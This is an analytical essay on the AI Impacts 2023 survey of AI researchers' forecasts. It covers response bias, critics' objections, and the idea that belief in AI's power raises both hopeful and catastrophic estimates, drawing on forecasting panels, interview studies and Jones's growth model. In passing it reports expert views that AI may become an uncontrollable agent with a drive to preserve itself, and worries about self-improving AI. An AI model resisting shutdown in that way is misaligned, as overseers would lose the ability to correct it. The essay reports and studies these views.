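About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, which is unremarkable for such a survey. A 2003 analysis that Grace and colleagues cite found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but suggested a rate of around 10% for those that sent more than 20,000 invitations. The University College London survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

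A low response rate distorts results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague and by paying $50, which gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. Grace reports in the FAQ that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that they could see only the first three pages. Extinction is mentioned on the third page, so it can't have put off many of them.

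Of the people who began the 2023 questionnaire, 95% finished it. Grace considers a worst case in which those who dropped out, and another 5% who skipped the extinction question, were the least worried. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

People who never began are a bigger worry, because there are nearly six of them for every respondent. Grace argues that only a massive bias could have produced a median of 5%, but a moderate one might be enough. About 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. For the median among everyone invited to fall below 5%, the share among those who didn't reply would have to be under *s*, where

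(0.15 × 58%) + (0.85 × *s*) = 50%, so *s* ≈ 49%.

If the two groups differed by nine percentage points, the median might be 3% or 4%. That would change the reported figure more than the overall finding. The difference would have to be far larger to mean that the typical researcher thinks catastrophe is practically impossible.

Women were only about 66% as likely to take part as invitees in general, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Their underrepresentation therefore slightly inflates the share of respondents who gave some probability to both extremes. If women were a tenth of the people invited, they made up roughly 6.6% of respondents. Even if the share were 20 points lower among women, correcting the balance would reduce the overall figure of 64% by only 0.7 points. Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they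 gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their underrepresentation slightly lowers the survey's estimates of that risk.

People who already feared AI may also have been more willing to answer. To test this, Grace looked only at respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which meant the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median for the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so the result doesn't depend on people who were already worried.

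But someone who can't remember ever thinking about a question is probably not giving a considered forecast when she answers it. Fox and Clemen found that the pull toward equal shares is stronger when people know less, so these respondents should be the most prone to it. The result that clears the survey of one bias therefore makes this one more likely.

### Objections from other AI researchers

Some AI researchers think the questions are slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questionnaire and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that tell respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher believes, and said almost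 any answer to them could support an alarming conclusion.

The five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist, and it is fair to criticize reports that leave this out. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist can give "extremely bad" 5% and see a headline that treats it as a prediction. But the assumption doesn't explain the answers about extinction, which were at least as high without it.

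Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how extinction would happen, and that such talk draws attention away from more urgent problems. But a more specific question might not have produced lower estimates. Of the three versions, the one that named a cause, the loss of control over AI, had the highest median, though it still left respondents to imagine the details. Grace told Scientific American that extinction shouldn't crowd out other subjects, but that at least one survey should ask about it. The questionnaire also covers misinformation, inequality and bias.

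Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said the survey should have included conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who specialise in ethics could well divide the 100% differently, so the results may not apply to them. Mitchell also suspected that junior people with fewer emails to answer were more likely to reply. This probably matters less, because the most-cited respondents were about as likely as the rest to give "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance.

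Other critics pointed to the funding AI Impacts has received from Open Philanthropy and other organisations with links to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and counts AI among the greatest threats to humanity. In the FAQ, Grace answers that such funding has been easy to find, which leaves little incentive to please anyone, and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. The funders did not choose the respondents' numbers, and the data are public. The funders' interests could still influence which questions a survey asks and which examples it gives. The examples in the five-outcome question are lopsided.

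Dietterich's most basic complaint was that most respondents weren't "performing a careful risk analysis" and didn't have to back up their predictions. Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, and calls them rough estimates. But she argues that people had often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute that. The forecasts are much less useful for telling how the researchers reached their numbers, since someone with a detailed argument and someone who felt uneasy about typing zero could both answer 5%.

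## Whether belief in AI's power raises both estimates

AI Impacts summed up the 2023 answers by writing that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". The published figures don't show whether this is true of individual researchers, but a belief that HLMI would greatly change the world could make it true. A researcher who holds that belief more strongly puts less probability on middling outcomes, which leaves more to divide between the best and the worst.

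### One belief, two estimates

Let *t* be the probability a researcher gives to HLMI transforming the world, and *g* the share of that probability she gives to a good transformation. For simplicity, suppose that every transformation ends at one of the two extremes, and that all other futures fall into the three middle outcomes. Then

extremely good = *t* × *g*, and extremely bad = *t* × (1 − *g*).

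Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that AI will transform the world, and thinks a good transformation is twice as likely as a bad one. She gives 13% to "extremely good", 7% to "extremely bad" and 80% to the middle. She then becomes convinced that machines able to do every job would speed up science, and raises the chance of transformation to 60%. Her view of how well it would go hasn't changed, so the split stays at 2 to 1. She now gives 40% to the best outcome and 20% to the worst, each three times its earlier value.

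Other differences between researchers would show up differently:

| Researcher | Extremely good | Three middle outcomes | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she started | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| Thinks AI more powerful | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Has no idea what will happen | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Likes AI more | 18% | 80% | 2% |

Liking AI more moves probability from the bad end to the good end. Ignorance is harder to distinguish from belief in AI's power because it also raises both extremes here. But it does so by pulling all five outcomes toward equal shares, which brings the two extremes closer together and can't raise their total above 40%. Belief in AI's power doesn't change the ratio between them and can raise their total as high as 100%. The average answers in 2023 were 23% for extremely good outcomes and 9% for extremely bad ones, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, so ignorance can't fully explain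 them.

Real researchers will disagree about the direction of a transformation as well as its likelihood. If their views on the two are unrelated, and *m* is the average of *g*, the covariance between the two extremes is

Var(*t*) × *m*(1 − *m*) − Var(*g*) × (average of *t*²).

Disagreement about AI's power pushes the correlation between the two estimates up, and disagreement about whether a transformation would go well pushes it down. Suppose half of a group puts the chance of transformation at 20% and half at 60%, and everyone divides that chance between an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. If, within each half, equal numbers give the good outcome five sixths and one half of the chance, the correlation between the two estimates is +0.22. If they instead give it all and one third, the correlation is −0.41, though the average split is still 2 to 1 in favor of the good outcome.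 Belief in AI's power can therefore raise both estimates without the two rising together across the group, if researchers disagree enough about whether a transformation would go well.

### Groups within the 2023 survey

If belief in AI's power raises both estimates, some groups of researchers should assign more probability than others to both extremes. Men assigned more than women to both, while most other characteristics that Grace and colleagues checked had no statistically significant relation to the answers. Among the British toxicologists, by contrast, women saw more risk than men. We would expect the gender difference among AI researchers if women think HLMI would change less. But the difference could also mean that men are more willing to give large numbers. Grace and colleagues don't report how big it is.

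Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They also gave more probability to "extremely good" outcomes and higher answers to the extinction questions, with a median of 10% compared with 5% for North America and Europe. This is consistent with belief in AI's power raising both estimates, although someone can expect HLMI sooner without expecting it to change more. But their median for "extremely bad" was no higher than anyone else's, and their median for "on balance bad" was lower. Industry researchers fit this explanation poorly, since they were slightly more hopeful than academics and no more worried.

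The results for how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines ought to be the most useful, but the article contradicts itself:

| | "Very little" or "a little" thought | "A lot" or "a great deal" |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "extremely good" more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Gave "extremely bad" more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |
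| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |

The first two rows, which suggest that thinking about AI makes people less hopeful and more fearful, can't be right if the medians are correct. If 71% of a group answered more than 10%, its median must be above 10%, but the article gives it as 5%. A group also can't have a median of 15% if only 41% of its members answered more than 10%.

The figures for the whole sample support the same conclusion. The two groups had 1,113 and 621 members, so the first two rows imply that about 1,000 of them gave "extremely bad" more than 10%. But only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave it at least 10%. That would leave fewer than 30 such people, or about 3%, among the roughly 970 who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. This is hard to believe when the groups on either side had 34% and 71%.

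Someone probably swapped the two percentages in the right-hand column and wrote "more than 10%" for "at least 10%". The second error also appears in the article's description of the answers about extinction. With both errors corrected, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave "extremely good" at least 10%, and 41% gave "extremely bad" at least 10%. These figures agree with all four medians and imply a share of 37% for the people in between, which falls between 34% and 41%. The preprint has the same four percentages as the journal article, so only the posted answers could confirm the swap.

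If the correction is right, people who had thought more gave more probability to both extremes. The gap for "extremely bad", 41% against 34%, is nearly three times its standard error, but the gap for "extremely good", 71% against 68%, could be due to chance. The other results lean the same way and need no correction. The median for "extremely good" was 15% for those who had thought more and 10% for those who had thought less. On the extinction questions, the medians were 9% and 5%.

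This counts against ignorance as the main explanation. If ignorance were the main reason, the people who had thought least about AI should have given the most even answers, but their medians were less even. This doesn't show that thinking about AI raises the estimates, since people who were already worried may have thought about it more. But worry alone wouldn't explain why people who had thought more also gave more probability to the best outcome. People who already believe that AI will be very powerful would have reason to think about it a lot and to give more probability to both extremes.

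The posted data also allow a more direct test. The survey asked some respondents how likely it is that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance". If belief in AI's power drives both estimates, respondents who thought this speedup likely should have given higher probabilities than the others to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes.

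### Forecasts that assume rapid progress

Groups that differ in how powerful they think AI will be also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that belief. Conditional forecasts avoid this problem because the same person predicts what would happen assuming weaker AI, and then assuming stronger AI.

METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested this in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year, a halving of it, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. They then repeated the estimates, assuming AI progress had become three times faster, and both groups' estimates rose significantly. This assumption therefore raised forecasts of both disasters and doubled energy use, which is a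 sign of explosive growth. However, growth that fast would not necessarily be good for people, and the pilot had only 18 participants.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since put similar questions to a much larger group. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026 the panel considered AI's dangers, as its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes. A few weeks later the panel considered the benefits, covered in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

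| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years | 2% | 10% |
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

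Assuming faster progress therefore raised both the gains and the harms experts expected. Under rapid progress, the median expert also expected rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate, and gave a roughly one-in-four chance that two more of the largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. If the experts had judged by feeling alone, a scenario that made AI look more beneficial should have made it look safer.

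The panel expected people around the world to be about as satisfied with their lives in 2040 as they are now, however fast AI advances. Someone who thinks of flourishing as satisfaction with life might expect longer lives and more wealth without giving much more probability to an "extremely good" outcome. The figures are group medians, and the institute's summaries don't show whether the experts who raised their estimates of the gains most also raised their estimates of the harms most. Finally, anyone who reads a slow and a rapid scenario side by side can guess that the answers should differ.

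The panel has something close to a measure of belief in AI's power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers on a scale that ranks technologies by how much they affect society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. On a separate question, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Comparing each expert's expected level with their forecasts of life expectancy and catastrophe would directly test whether belief in AI's power raises both estimates.

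### Disagreement about what powerful AI would do

Everyone who answered the five-outcome question had to assume HLMI, so belief in AI's power here has to be about what very capable machines would do to the world, not whether they are coming. That belief can be a common cause of both estimates only if researchers disagree about those effects even when they agree on what the machines can do.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy under the same kinds of scenario for AI progress. Economists and AI experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. Among economists, the range of plausible outcomes also widened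 under rapid progress.

Their typical forecasts fell far short of a transformation. In a world where AI surpasses people at most tasks, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force instead of 62% and the richest tenth of households owning 80% of all wealth. The United States grew at a similar rate after the Second World War. A researcher could accept that HLMI will exist and still put most of her probability on the middle outcomes if she shares this view, but not if she expects machines to do decades of science in a few years.

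Researchers who explain their own reasoning often start from AI's power. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Eighteen of the 25 argued that it would amplify every other danger. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Another worried about self-improving AI because they expected it to become more capable "across the board".

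Those who were less worried often doubted AI's power. Several, mostly academics, thought that a shortage of computing power or good ideas would keep AI from improving itself explosively. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research and regularly discussed its dangers at work. Field and colleagues recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, so the numbers are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The interviews support a link between belief in AI's power and worry about its dangers, but because they concentrated on risks, they don't show whether the same people also expect more good.

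An earlier survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), found a different pattern, with beliefs falling into two clusters. Experts in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and they thought others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. People in the first cluster tended to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted it soon gave the statement that we can always turn AI off an average of 3.4 out of 5, while those who would never build it gave it 1.8.

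In the example's terms, these experts disagree about *g*, the share of transformations that go well, at least as much as about *t*. If those who want AGI soon also expect more good from it, Field has found the inverse link rather than a common cause. But he asked when people wanted AGI, not how much good they expected, and someone might want it soon because she thinks it harmless and moderately useful. The safety researchers, of whom there were only about ten, worried most about catastrophe and were also the most inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI (3.57 on the same scale, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry).

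Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a survey of people with an unusually strong belief in AI's power. The 421 participants were readers of the AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, which had asked them to forecast AI progress during 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the combined forecast of the 2023 researchers gave it an even chance only by 2047. Three quarters gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, while 38% of the researchers gave them at least 10%. High expectations and high fears clearly occur together in this group, though its members chose to follow a publication concerned with AI's dangers. Epoch AI gives no figure for "extremely good" outcomes, so we again can't tell whether believers in AI's power also consider those more likely.

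Once someone is nearly certain that AI will be transformative, more belief in its power can't raise both estimates, because moderate outcomes already have almost no probability left to lose. Yudkowsky, for example, came to think AI is the most dangerous technology because it is the most powerful. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate of catastrophe as almost 100%, which leaves hardly any probability for the best outcome. In a survey of people who all share his confidence in AI's power, those who gave one extreme a higher probability would have to give the other a lower one.

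### Growth and extinction from the same technology

An economic model shows how a person could coherently expect both great benefit and great risk from AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) considers AI that may speed up growth and may also kill everyone. He imagines a planner who decides how long society should use it. In his best-known result, the planner would use AI for 40 years, making consumption 55 times as large but accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction (notes on a talk in a Princeton lecture series, Markus Academy, 2025).

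Those numbers correspond to continuous growth of 10% a year and a 1% chance of extinction each year. Both add up the longer people use the technology:

| Years of use | Consumption, if humanity survives | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 times today's | 10% |
| 20 | 7.4 times | 18% |
| 40 | 55 times | 33% |

The planner stops when another year of growth is no longer worth another year of risk. With the logarithmic utility that Jones uses here, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so growth matters less and less compared with staying alive. Let *u* be the value of a year of life today, measured in years of consumption. After *T* years of use, expected wellbeing is

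e^(−0.01*T*) × (*u* + 0.1*T*),

which is highest when *T* = 100 − 10*u*. A value of 6 gives the 40 years. At 10 or more, the planner never uses AI at all.

Longer lives change the acceptable risk of extinction more than wealth does. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that if AI cut mortality in half, the risk people should accept could jump from 4% to "25 percent or even more". Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, and they can be weighed directly against the years extinction would take away.

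In this model, using AI for longer makes the gains larger, not more probable, but it can still raise both answers to the five-outcome question. Suppose a respondent counts a tenfold rise in consumption as "extremely good". If she expects people to use AI for 20 years, consumption won't rise that much, so she gives the good extreme 0% and extinction 18%. If she expects 40 years, she gives the good extreme 67% and extinction 33%. Jones chose the rates to explore a decision, so his results aren't evidence about how dangerous AI is or how AI researchers think.

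### Whether both estimates rest on exaggeration

A sceptic can agree that belief in AI's power raises both estimates, but argue that researchers hold this belief because they have accepted the hype. If they overrate what AI will do, they will expect too much good and too much harm. If the researcher in the example was right when she put the chance of transformation at 20%, then raising it to 60% made her probabilities of very good and very bad outcomes both three times too high.

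Claims about AI may be exaggerated. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims are made with "at least one eye on marketing". Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said that AI companies have an incentive to over-promise because they depend on investors. In 2023, 55% of the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

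But the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found no shared meaning for "hype". Some people meant that investors overvalue AI companies, others that the technology itself is less promising than it looks. Investors can lose money on a technology that later changes the world, so only the second complaint bears on these estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu made a version of it in 2024, when he calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. But his estimate covers the near-term use of AI and has little bearing on machines that outdo people at every task.

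Marketing is a poor explanation for the researchers' fears. Company employees have the most to gain from it, but academics gave "extremely bad" outcomes the same median probability as they did. Believers in rapid progress haven't consistently overestimated it either. According to Epoch AI, the 421 forecasters were close to right about several difficult tests of AI ability in 2025, and they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated the share of Americans who would call technology the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when it was about 0.6%. One of the company researchers interviewed said that years of arguments that AI would stall "just turned out to be false".

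One year's record weakens the claim that enthusiasts always expect too much, though it can't show that AI will transform the world. Exaggerating AI's power would also inflate both estimates, so someone who dismisses the fear of catastrophe because AI will never be that powerful must lower their hope of extraordinary benefits in the same proportion, unless they have a separate reason to think powerful AI would be safe. If researchers underestimate AI's power, their estimates of catastrophe and flourishing are both too low.

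Researchers' belief in AI's power would explain why their two estimates go together, whether or not that belief is correct. A surveyor whose tape measure has stretched gets both the length and the width of a field wrong by the same proportion, so his measurements can fit together without being accurate. In METR's pilot, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of extreme events by similar proportions when they assumed faster progress. But without that assumption, the experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%, so at least one group must be badly wrong.
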